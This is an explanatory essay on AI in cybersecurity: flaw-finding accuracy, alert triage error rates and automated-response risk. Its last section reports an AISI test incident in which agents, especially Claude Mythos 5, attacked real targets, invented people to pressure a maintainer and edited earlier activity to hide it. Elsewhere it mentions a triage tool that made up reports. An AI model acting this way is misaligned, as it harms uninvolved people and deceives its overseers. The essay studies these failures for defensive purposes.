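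The dashboard can't count the flaws that Claude missed, and a system could have a perfect true positive rate by reporting only the ten findings it was most confident in. Even an empty list from one system is weak evidence that software is safe. In late August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's tool, Codex Security, showed an empty list. Within days, a system from the security company AISLE produced 29 reports, and curl's team accepted six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities. This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort works for AISLE and was advertising its product, but curl's maintainers decided which reports to accept.

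### Rating how serious a flaw is

Claude rates each finding as critical, high, medium or low before anyone outside Anthropic sees it. Carlini and colleagues compared these ratings with those of expert contractors on 198 reports in April. The two sets of ratings matched exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called this impressive but incomplete, because it does not show how many false alarms Claude's unfiltered output contained.

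By November Anthropic had ratings from both Claude and the firms for 1,868 findings, and agreement was almost the same, at 88.0% and 97.9%:

| Claude's rating | Firms: critical | Firms: high | Firms: medium | Firms: low | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

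The 97.9% is weak evidence of skill because the firms rated most of these flaws high. A system that called every flaw "high" without reading any code would have been within one level of the firms' rating 97.1% of the time. It would have matched their rating exactly only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for Claude, so Claude's ratings reflect some skill. Claude did worst on "critical", the rating most likely to make a security team put other work aside. The firms agreed with only 56% of its "critical" ratings.

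The findings in this comparison are also a favourable selection, because they come from the ledger of flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In November, among findings that the firms agreed belonged on the ledger, they confirmed 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings as high or critical. In May, the figure was 69% among all findings that Claude had rated high or critical and reviewers had found to be real. Claude may have improved, but the more likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic reports severe flaws first, so many of the flaws that reviewers downgraded never reached the ledger.

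Maintainers agree with Claude's severity ratings much less often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among findings in the ledger rated by both, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. Echo compared Claude's ratings of 27 published vulnerabilities with those of maintainers and independent scorers. Fourteen differed, and Claude's rating was too high in 13 of them. Of the eight flaws Claude called critical, only one kept that rating.

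In two of Echo's cases, Claude overestimated how serious a flaw was. It rated a flaw in Temporal, a server program, as critical because an attacker could take control of other users' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Claude also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO as critical. An outside firm rated it high, and MinIO's maintainers settled on medium because the attack required a powerful credential and only let the attacker read data.

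In both cases Claude identified what the flaw could do but gave too little weight to what an attacker needed first. Anthropic says maintainers apply their own rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says the company generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree. A maintainer might have reasons to play down a flaw, but others can check a claim that the attack requires a particular credential.

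Even a maintainer's rating may be wrong for a particular organisation. MinIO's maintainers don't know whether a hospital uses it to store laboratory results or just canteen menus. Rating each bug correctly on its own could also leave a dangerous combination at the bottom of the queue. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that the internet company Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits.

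### Why early users reported different error rates

In May 2026 companies and developers who had tried Mythos Preview and similar models published very different accounts of them:

- Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but about 30% of the models' reports were false positives, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*.
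- Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic, which reported this, gave no figure for either rate.
- curl's maintainers received five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and accepted one, of low severity, as Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts.
- XBOW, which sells AI-run penetration tests, praised the model's reading of source code but found that it overstated how much its findings mattered in practice. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, describes the tests.
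- The network company Cisco wrote that a leading model's claims were "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless", as Axios reports.

These accounts can all be accurate, because the companies searched different code and counted different things.

#### The code

curl has 176,000 lines of code, and people have audited it for years. Other AI tools had also prompted 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding eight to ten months. The base rate of real flaws in curl is therefore low, which pulls down the true positive rate. A company that scans its internal code with such a model for the first time will probably find many easy flaws.

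#### Information about the system

The curl team did not regard three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl as flaws, because its documentation already described these shortcomings. Palo Alto Networks' false positive rate fell as the company trained the models on the environment they were searching. Ziegler likewise found that Mythos Preview needed precise instructions and an explicit threat model, which states who might attack the system and what they can already do. With a threat model, Claude might have rated Temporal's flaw correctly.

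#### Verification

According to the Mythos report on curl, the model rechecked every candidate by inspecting the source code, but four of the five still failed to convince curl's team. A model can repeat its mistake when it rereads the code, so the second check is not an independent test.

XBOW counts a finding in its benchmark only if the system has produced a working exploit. Removing access to the live website lowered performance more than removing the source code, even though all the flaws were visible in the code. Mythos Preview's performance fell less than other models' without the website, but it still did better when it could test the live site.

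Cisco similarly found that requiring a model to make "checkable" claims and then verify them helped more than telling it to be careful. Running the program once is enough to check a claim like "this input makes the program write past the end of this buffer", whereas "this function is unsafe" is hard to check. Cisco's *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* presents a design built around verifiable findings. One agent looks for flaws, another validates them, and a tracker records which parts of the software the system has examined, according to Techzine's *Cisco open sources Foundry Security Spec for CISO ready agents*. The tracker matters because the findings can all be true even if the system skipped half the code.

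A company's false-positive rate also depends on whether it counts errors before or after people review the output. Cisco later claimed a rate under 3%. flyingpenguin's *Cisco’s Mythos Post Throws Anthropic Under the Bus*, a hostile blog post, argues that this must be the rate after people had filtered the output. If so, the figure is compatible with Cisco's earlier remark about unreviewed output. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, which draws on more than 500 hours of tests, also describes the model's findings as noisy and in need of heavy validation.

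#### The definition of a vulnerability

curl's experience with OSS Scanner in November shows how much the definition matters. Anthropic's service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low and one medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
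| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The true positive rate is 11% counting only the findings that the curl project accepts as vulnerabilities, and 91% counting every real problem. The second figure is close to the firms' 94.2%, but the two are not directly comparable because the firms were asked to confirm vulnerabilities specifically. However, the firms also accepted findings outside a project's threat model, so they might have accepted some of curl's 36 ordinary bugs.

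curl had recently raised its own standard for calling something a vulnerability, so part of the low rate comes from the maintainers. Even so, 80% of these reports were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% among the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

The batch is among the newest field results, but it doesn't measure any one model's progress, because OSS Scanner uses several Claude models and curl's code had changed since May. AI-written reports have clearly improved since the invented debugging session. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) calls them "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". In his October slides, he describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

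### What a team can delegate

A security team can let an AI system search for vulnerabilities, provided that the team doesn't take an empty result as proof that the software is safe. The system should test each suspected vulnerability before reporting it, because a false report takes up a person's time, while a wrong guess during the search uses only some computing time.

The system can also reproduce the flaw, as long as it works on an isolated copy and a separate program decides whether the test passed. For the hospital's search page, that program would look for the imaginary patient's result. The hospital's staff must first specify who may see which results, but after that nobody needs to judge how persuasive the report is.

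A team can also base a first severity rating on tests if it breaks the rating into smaller claims. The system can try the exploit from an ordinary account and from outside the network, and check whether the exploit lets it change results or only read them. A test from an ordinary account should have exposed the mistake about Temporal. The hospital's doctors must judge how much harm a false potassium reading could do, because testing a copy of the server can't establish that.

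Teams should be more cautious about letting a system dismiss findings than about letting it confirm them. A successful exploit proves that a flaw is real, but a failed attempt may only mean that the model wasn't good enough. Ziegler found that Mythos Preview rejected false positives better than many earlier models but sometimes threw out real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria. A team could automatically accept findings that pass a test and have a different system or a person review serious claims that fail. How many of those claims to review depends on how much damage a missed flaw would do.

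Proposed patches need their own tests. Stenberg found that some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often people had to write the fix. The one report that curl's team called completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

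## Deciding whether an alert is an attack and how to respond

A team that doubts a report of a code flaw can run the program again to see whether it crashes. An alert describes a single past event on a system in use, which analysts can't repeat. They can search the logs from around that time, but those may be the only evidence.

### Why alerts are harder to judge than flaws

Real attacks are rare among alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied alerts at a working security operations centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, according to the summary in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). Only 0.01% of the alerts, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 27% came from attempts that didn't compromise anything. In 49% of cases, the detection rule correctly matched activity that had a business reason.

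Alerts on activity with a business reason are hard to classify because the rule correctly detected the activity. The hospital radiologist did log in from abroad, for instance, and the analyst still has to work out why. Analysts may also disagree about failed attempts. When a firewall blocks a hostile connection, one analyst may file the alert as malicious because somebody attacked, and another as harmless because nothing got in.

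Often nobody learns which alerts were real. An analyst who passes a harmless alert to a colleague will probably hear about the mistake. But *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review. If the alert was real, the team might find the intruder months later, or never. A centre's records therefore contain alerts marked harmless only because nobody showed otherwise, and teams use these records to train and test AI systems.

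Sometimes the fact needed to decide whether an alert is an attack isn't in any record. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant in the security operations centre of a large university. Fifteen of the alerts the assistant investigated were about computers connecting to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a private machine reachable from the internet. The assistant called these alerts uncertain because an intruder might well set up such a tunnel. The analysts closed all fifteen as harmless because students at the university set up tunnels all the time, which the assistant had no tool to find out.

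### Twenty attacks among a million events

Suppose that a centre records a million events a day and that 20 of them belong to attacks. Its detector flags 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These sound like excellent figures, but 0.1% of 999,980 is about 1,000, so the analysts get about 1,000 false alerts for 20 real ones. The chance that a given alert is real is:

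(20 × 0.99) ÷ (20 × 0.99 + 999,980 × 0.001) = 19.8 ÷ 1,019.8 ≈ 1.9%

Expecting this figure to be close to 99% is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the idea to security with similar numbers. Its example is a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that each leave ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off.

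Now add an AI system that sorts the alerts before anyone reads them. Suppose that it keeps 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| Flagged by the detector | 19.8 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Passed to analysts by the AI | 18.8 | 50 | 27% |
| Dismissed by the AI | 1.0 | 950 | 0.1% |

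The analysts now have 69 alerts to read instead of 1,020, and more than a quarter of those 69 are real. To get the same result without AI, the team would need a detector that raises a twentieth as many false alarms. However, the AI dismisses one real alert a day, in addition to the one attack that the detector misses every five days or so.

Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the analysts would have done otherwise. A team with more alerts than it can read already misses attacks, even though nobody has decided to dismiss them. Ten analysts who each work eight hours and spend ten minutes on an alert can read 480 a day. If they picked 480 of the 1,020 at random, they would see about nine of the real attacks. With the AI, they can read the 69 alerts it leaves them in under twelve hours of combined work and see almost 19.

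If the AI dismisses one alert, analysts may still catch the attack through other alerts from the same intrusion. In Axelsson's example, the 20 malicious events come from two intrusions, so each might produce ten alerts. However, the AI's mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. If it misinterprets what an intruder is doing, it may dismiss all ten alerts for the same reason. It is also more likely to dismiss alerts from an intruder who takes care to look like an ordinary employee than from a clumsy one.

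The team would find it hard to measure how often the AI dismisses a real attack. If analysts recheck ten dismissed alerts a day, chosen at random, they will find a real attack about once every three months. They could learn faster by staging harmless attacks and counting how many the AI dismisses, although this only measures how well it recognises the attacks they thought of.

The base rate also makes many test scores look better than they are. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96% on a test of 100 alerts, half of them real. It recognised all 50 real alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones, so 93% of the alerts it labelled real were real. At the same error rates, it would label 80 false alerts as real among the 1,020 above, along with the 20 real ones, so only 20% of the alerts it labelled real would be real. It would still be a very useful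 filter, but if a team let it disable an account for every alert it labelled real, four out of five of those actions would be mistakes.

### Evidence from working centres

Few researchers have tested AI triage in working security operations centres. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, May 2026) surveyed 87 core studies. Only nine used real data from an operations centre or a live deployment. Six of those nine were peer-reviewed tests of a system, and the survey's authors disclose that they co-wrote four of the six.

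Some results were very good, and one system caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts at a single organisation. But the six peer-reviewed systems used older kinds of machine learning, not large language models. The two studies of language models were Microsoft's trial of its own product and a preprint about one organisation, where analysts mostly used GPT-4 to understand commands and edit text. Only one of the 87 studies showed that a system worked in more than one environment. Ndichu and colleagues, funded by Japan's communications ministry, conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous AI for security-critical decisions.

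Two field studies have appeared since. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in the university's centre, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded their work. Their assistant was a language model that ran on the centre's own hardware. It looked up the addresses and devices in an alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It could read the centre's systems but couldn't change them. During the last four months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, the centre's case files for alerts.

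The analysts used at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of their final reports, but they kept its verdict in only 67%:

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts also deleted the assistant's recommended action in 34 cases, including two where someone had already taken it. The assistant was evidently better at gathering evidence than at deciding what it meant for this university. Most disagreements arose because the assistant was more cautious than the analysts.

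A missed attack would most likely be among the 38 tickets that both the analysts and the assistant called benign. The analysts had read the assistant's draft before they decided, so their agreement isn't an independent check. They also chose which tickets to give it. The three who used it most estimated it saved them 30 to 50% of their time, but nobody had timed their work without it.

The other field study is much larger. For *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with the security centre of an internet company that serves billions of people. Three of the researchers work for a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent. SherAgent starts from an alert and searches backwards through the logs for how the attacker got in. In one case, it traced a program's contact with a malicious address to a script that someone had downloaded as a text file and then renamed. The logs contained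 no record of the program running the script, so SherAgent inferred the link from the text of a command that showed the renaming.

SherAgent processed 53,849 live alerts over several months, taking less than four minutes and costing less than ten cents for each. The researchers checked ten a day, 980 in total, and found that SherAgent had identified the origin of the activity in over 96% of them. If the sample is typical, it failed to do so for up to about 2,000 of the unchecked alerts. The study didn't measure how often SherAgent would wrongly dismiss an attack.

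The company's previous AI tool had reported a success rate for itself that looked high and gave no reason to replace it. When the researchers checked its work by hand in January 2026, they found that the true rate was 64.7%. They mainly blame plausible reports that the model had made up.

### How agents come to dismiss real attacks

To measure how often agents miss attacks, researchers need to know which alerts came from attacks, and they can't get that information from a live centre. Tsegai and colleagues therefore replayed four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack. Each agent received 1,247 alerts, one at a time, of which the attack had caused 225. For each alert, the agent had to search the logs and either dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst.

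In a test of five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which ran at most three searches and then decided, performed best. The worst wrote and answered its own checking questions before deciding. It used more than six times as much text as the simplest and missed 70% of the attack alerts.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. When none of an agent's searches returned any records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, but it may also mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Since most alerts are harmless, an agent that dismisses an alert whenever it finds nothing will usually be right, and its owners may never notice that it does this.

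Asking the agent to reconsider its decisions made them less accurate overall. When one design reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. The design with the checking questions corrected 25 and got 132 wrong that had been correct. The first design usually found no new evidence during the review and only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

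Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. The second tries to refute that verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. The third decides between them or orders more searches, and it may not dismiss an alert just because the searches found nothing. It needs evidence of a harmless explanation, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones.

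This large improvement doesn't seem to require an expensive model, since a small free one did equally well on a subset of the alerts. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models might miss fewer attacks even in the simple designs. There are two reasons not to expect AIDA to perform as well in a working centre.

In the staged attack, scans for hidden directories and website weaknesses produced 220 of the 225 alerts. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the attacker gained extra privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few to judge AIDA by, but they are the ones a security team would least want to miss.

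The alerts also included far more attacks than most queues do. AIDA wrongly escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, a centre that received 100,000 harmless alerts a day would have nearly 1,200 false alarms.

### Why agreement with analysts is not accuracy

Vendors make stronger claims for their products than researchers do. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that companies such as Radiant Security and Dropzone AI advertise AI that investigates alerts from start to finish, with large gains in speed. A vendor may also report how often its system agrees with human analysts about alerts. Such a figure is unverified until someone independent has checked it, and even a correct figure can mislead.

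A product that agrees with analysts on 98% of alerts may still miss every attack. In the example with a million events, 1,000 of the 1,020 alerts are false, so a program that dismissed every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 98% of the time and find no attacks. A buyer should ask how many real attacks there were and how many of them the product escalated.

Agreement may also be high because one side has copied the other. *CORTEX* describes a system that learns triage by imitating analysts' past decisions. If the analysts always closed a certain kind of alert without looking, the system will learn to close it too, and the two will agree even when both miss an attack. At the university, the assistant's draft could instead influence the analyst.

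Disagreement also doesn't always mean that the AI was wrong. In seven of the university's tickets, the assistant labeled the alert malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. Banstola and colleagues found one clear error, in which the assistant reported malware mentioned in the alert's background notes as if it were on the computer. They thought either label was reasonable for the other six. In four of those, the firewall had already dropped traffic that looked like an attack, and the assistant and analyst differed on whether a blocked attack counts as malicious.

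For a fair test, analysts would have to judge a sample of alerts without seeing the AI's verdicts, and someone else would have to settle any disagreements between them and the AI. The sample would also need enough known attacks to show how often the AI misses them.

### Reversibility and blast radius

A security team could judge an alert well and still choose a harmful response. In *Why judgment is emerging as cybersecurity's defining skill* (2026), Dimitrios Bougioukas gives the example of a service account (one that software uses to log in by itself) that was logging in far more often than usual, from an unfamiliar computer, at three in the morning. The recommendation was to disable the account while someone investigated.

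An analyst looked further back and found the same burst of logins, from the same computer at the same hour, four times a year. The logins were part of closing the company's quarterly accounts. Disabling the account would have stopped the company's financial settlement halfway, and staff would have needed days to fix it.

Unlike the explanation for the students' tunnels, this one was in the logs. A system that compared the account with its behaviour over the past year, rather than the past month, might have found it. Other facts are harder to supply, such as that a critical process depends on a server everyone thinks is unimportant. *Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 27 security experts, mostly senior managers, who wanted people to bring this sort of knowledge about the organisation into final decisions. Their views predate today's agents, but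 better models don't remove the problem if nobody has written the facts down.

Bougioukas argues that an organisation shouldn't decide how freely an AI may act mainly by how confident the system is or how severe the threat looks. Neither reveals what will happen after the action. The organisation should instead weigh how easily staff could undo the action (its reversibility) and how much else it could harm (its blast radius), and the two need separate answers:

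| Action | How staff would undo it | What happens if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine one email attachment | Release it | One person waits for a file |
| Erase one infected laptop | Restore a backup, if there is one | One person loses work, and investigators lose evidence |
| Isolate a domain controller | Reconnect it | People across the organisation may be unable to log in |
| Send a faulty update to every computer | Repair the computers, perhaps one by one | Most work stops |

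A rule that let an AI take any reversible action would allow it to isolate a domain controller, a server that checks logins for a whole network of Windows computers. The server is easy to reconnect, but isolating it at the wrong moment could cause an outage throughout the organisation.

Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. An administrator can switch the service account back on with a click, but the settlement will still have stopped halfway. A hospital can reconnect its laboratory server in a minute, but by then a doctor may have treated a patient without the test result. Before calling an action reversible, a team should check how long the organisation can tolerate the action as well as how long it takes to reverse.

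Blast radius also grows with repetition. Disabling one account affects one person, so a cautious manager might let an AI do it without approval. But if the AI misreads a routine software change as an attack, it might disable 3,000 accounts in a few minutes without breaking any rules. An hourly limit on how many accounts it may disable would catch this mistake even if nobody had foreseen it.

The worst recent example of a wide blast radius was a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024. No AI decision was involved. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike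 sent out updates of this kind quickly so that customers could recognise new attack methods, and this one had gone to everyone at once. The company later promised to release such updates in stages.

The same could happen with an AI system that thousands of organisations use. Analysts at separate organisations would make different mistakes on different days, but copies of one model could all mistake the same harmless event for an attack in the same hour. Each organisation might have approved the system after considering only the damage it could do to that organisation.

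### The argument from speed

Many people accept all this and still think AI should act first. Suppose an intruder enters the hospital's network through an office computer at three in the morning and can reach the laboratory server within minutes. The analyst on duty needs longer than that to read the alert, and the person authorised to disconnect the server is asleep, so waiting for approval favours the intruder. Disconnecting one office computer for an hour would cause little disruption, while an attack on the laboratory could disrupt care for weeks. They think the system should therefore disconnect the computer at once and let a person decide in the morning whether to reconnect it.

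An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that, in national defence, if an adversary's machines can attack without waiting for anyone, a defender whose machines wait for a person at each decision will always be slower. AI can shorten the time it takes to notice and understand an attack, but not the time a person takes to decide.

#### How fast attackers are

Attackers have become faster at using newly published flaws. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, measures the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack that uses it. The Cipher Brief reports that this average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028.

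According to *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reports that the average time to exploit is now minus seven days, meaning that on average the attack comes a week before the patch. A few very early attacks could produce that average even if most came after the patch. For example, it would also be minus seven if attackers used nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it. But if the figure is even roughly typical, approving patches faster can't prevent these attacks, because no patch exists yet, so the defender has to notice the intruder and contain the damage.

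Containment depends more on how fast an intruder moves once inside a particular network, which neither figure shows. Li and colleagues examined 596 alerts by hand and found that most of the attacks ended within four hours, though some lasted more than a day and a few as long as a month. The AI in the 2025 espionage campaign also took hours to break in and collect data. But an intruder may do the damage early, and attackers who use AI will probably get faster.

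#### How slow approval is

People are faster than the argument suggests if they are looking. Li and colleagues found that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a severe alert. At the university, the three busiest analysts typically closed a ticket 8 to 21 minutes after giving it to the assistant. An analyst who started at once could stop many four-hour attacks well before they finished.

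Analysts often can't start work on an alert immediately. Some of the university's tickets stayed open for days because people went home or had other work. A hospital could reduce this delay by using AI to put the most urgent alerts first, or by paying someone to work at night. If it can do neither, the case for letting a system act alone is much stronger at night than during the day.

Approval is rarely the slow part of patching. The Cipher Brief raises the concern that an AI could write a patch in minutes, only for the patch to wait for a reviewer, but the hospital's patch may also have to wait for testing, the manufacturer's consent and a quiet hour for the restart. If testing takes three weeks and approval takes ten minutes, removing the approval saves less than 0.1% of the total time, so faster testing would help far more.

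#### What a wrong response costs

The argument also holds only if acting on a false alert does little harm. That is usually true for one office computer. But in the example with a million events, a system that acted on every alert the AI passed on would take about 50 wrong actions a day to deal with 19 real alerts. A hospital might accept that if each wrong action locks somebody's laptop for ten minutes, but not if one of them disconnects the laboratory from the network. How many wrong actions are worth accepting to stop one attack depends on how much harm each would do.

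A fast automatic response can stop attackers, but they can also exploit it to make its mistakes more harmful. If an intruder learns that a hospital's system disables any account with suspicious logins, they can create such logins on surgeons' accounts to lock the surgeons out. Attackers may also be able to plant instructions for the AI in the logs it reads. Ndichu and colleagues expect this danger to grow as language models gain the power to act.

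Czarniak would let AI speed up triage and recommend a response, but allow only fixed, tested procedures to carry it out. The proposal is sensible, though Mandiant has an interest in it because it sells advice on such systems. Fixed procedures prevent an agent from inventing a destructive way to contain an attack, but not from acting at the wrong time. A well-tested procedure for disabling accounts would have stopped the quarterly settlement just as an improvised one would.

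A hospital could reduce that danger by making the first response small and temporary. The system might cut an office computer off from everything except the security team for 30 minutes, then reconnect it unless an analyst extends the block. It would have to leave the laboratory server and the domain controller connected. The block would give the analyst time to read the evidence, and a false alert would interrupt somebody's work for only half an hour. An intruder might wait out the block if no analyst reviewed the alert, so at night the hospital might keep it in place until morning.

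#### Why the argument is weaker for attack

The Cipher Brief itself says that rules should distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from uncontained ones. With those distinctions in place, the argument from speed supports much less than it seems to. It is strong for disconnecting one's own computer while an intruder is using it, because every minute of delay helps the intruder and the owner can restore the connection.

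Breaking into the intruder's computer is different because it may belong to an innocent company that the intruder has also attacked, and the defender can't reverse what happens there by reconnecting a cable. It is also seldom as urgent. Disconnecting the hospital's own machine stops the intruder from using it, and officials can then take the time to find out whose computer they would be attacking. An exception would be an attack that the defender can stop only at its source. Even then, the need for speed is a reason for officials to prepare and authorise a narrow operation in advance rather than leave the decision to an AI system, since a system that acts within minutes has no more time than they do to find out who owns the machine.

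## Deciding what an agent is permitted to do

Anyone who wants to break into a computer lawfully has to find out who owns it and whether someone with authority has agreed. Whether to leave this decision to an AI agent depends on three things that are easy to confuse: its skill at carrying out the attack, its ability to tell whether anyone has authorised the attack, and what it then does. Researchers can test the second by asking the agent. An agent could be an excellent hacker and correctly answer every question about what it may attack, and still attack someone who hasn't given permission.

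### Skill

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses for tests. By December two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, the hardest network AISI has built, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models did so without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

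GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

Turning off the safeguards revealed the model's skill without adding to it. The lack of defenders in the tests matters more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, gives GPT-6 Astra an average score of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion. The model also failed to break into fully hardened targets, so an alert security team might still stop it. And 12 straight successes on one network don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed there, since a model with a true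 success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty.

A hospital that orders a test of its own network can tell its security team to let the test proceed, so the agent doesn't have to avoid detection. In such tests, agents' lack of skill is no longer the main reason to leave exploitation to people.

### The July 2026 test

AISI had already seen agents act against real people and organisations during testing. In July 2026, across 122 runs, it gave seven models challenges on two simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and found that some agents had spent part of the previous few days acting against real targets.

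In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) together give these figures:

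| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

The 21% figure is for one model under unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Nobody had told the agents to leave the open internet alone or not to deceive people. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible within its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

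During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply mistaken real people for simulated ones, better information should have stopped it.

### Telling the model that its target is real

AISI tested that explanation by replaying the attack. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue from there, with another program imitating the internet so nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

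Mythos 5's answers improved as the evidence grew, and with about four additions it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. A model might obey such a rule more reliably in the operator's instructions, where it would normally appear, than in a summary.

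Six of the seven models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the worst case. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

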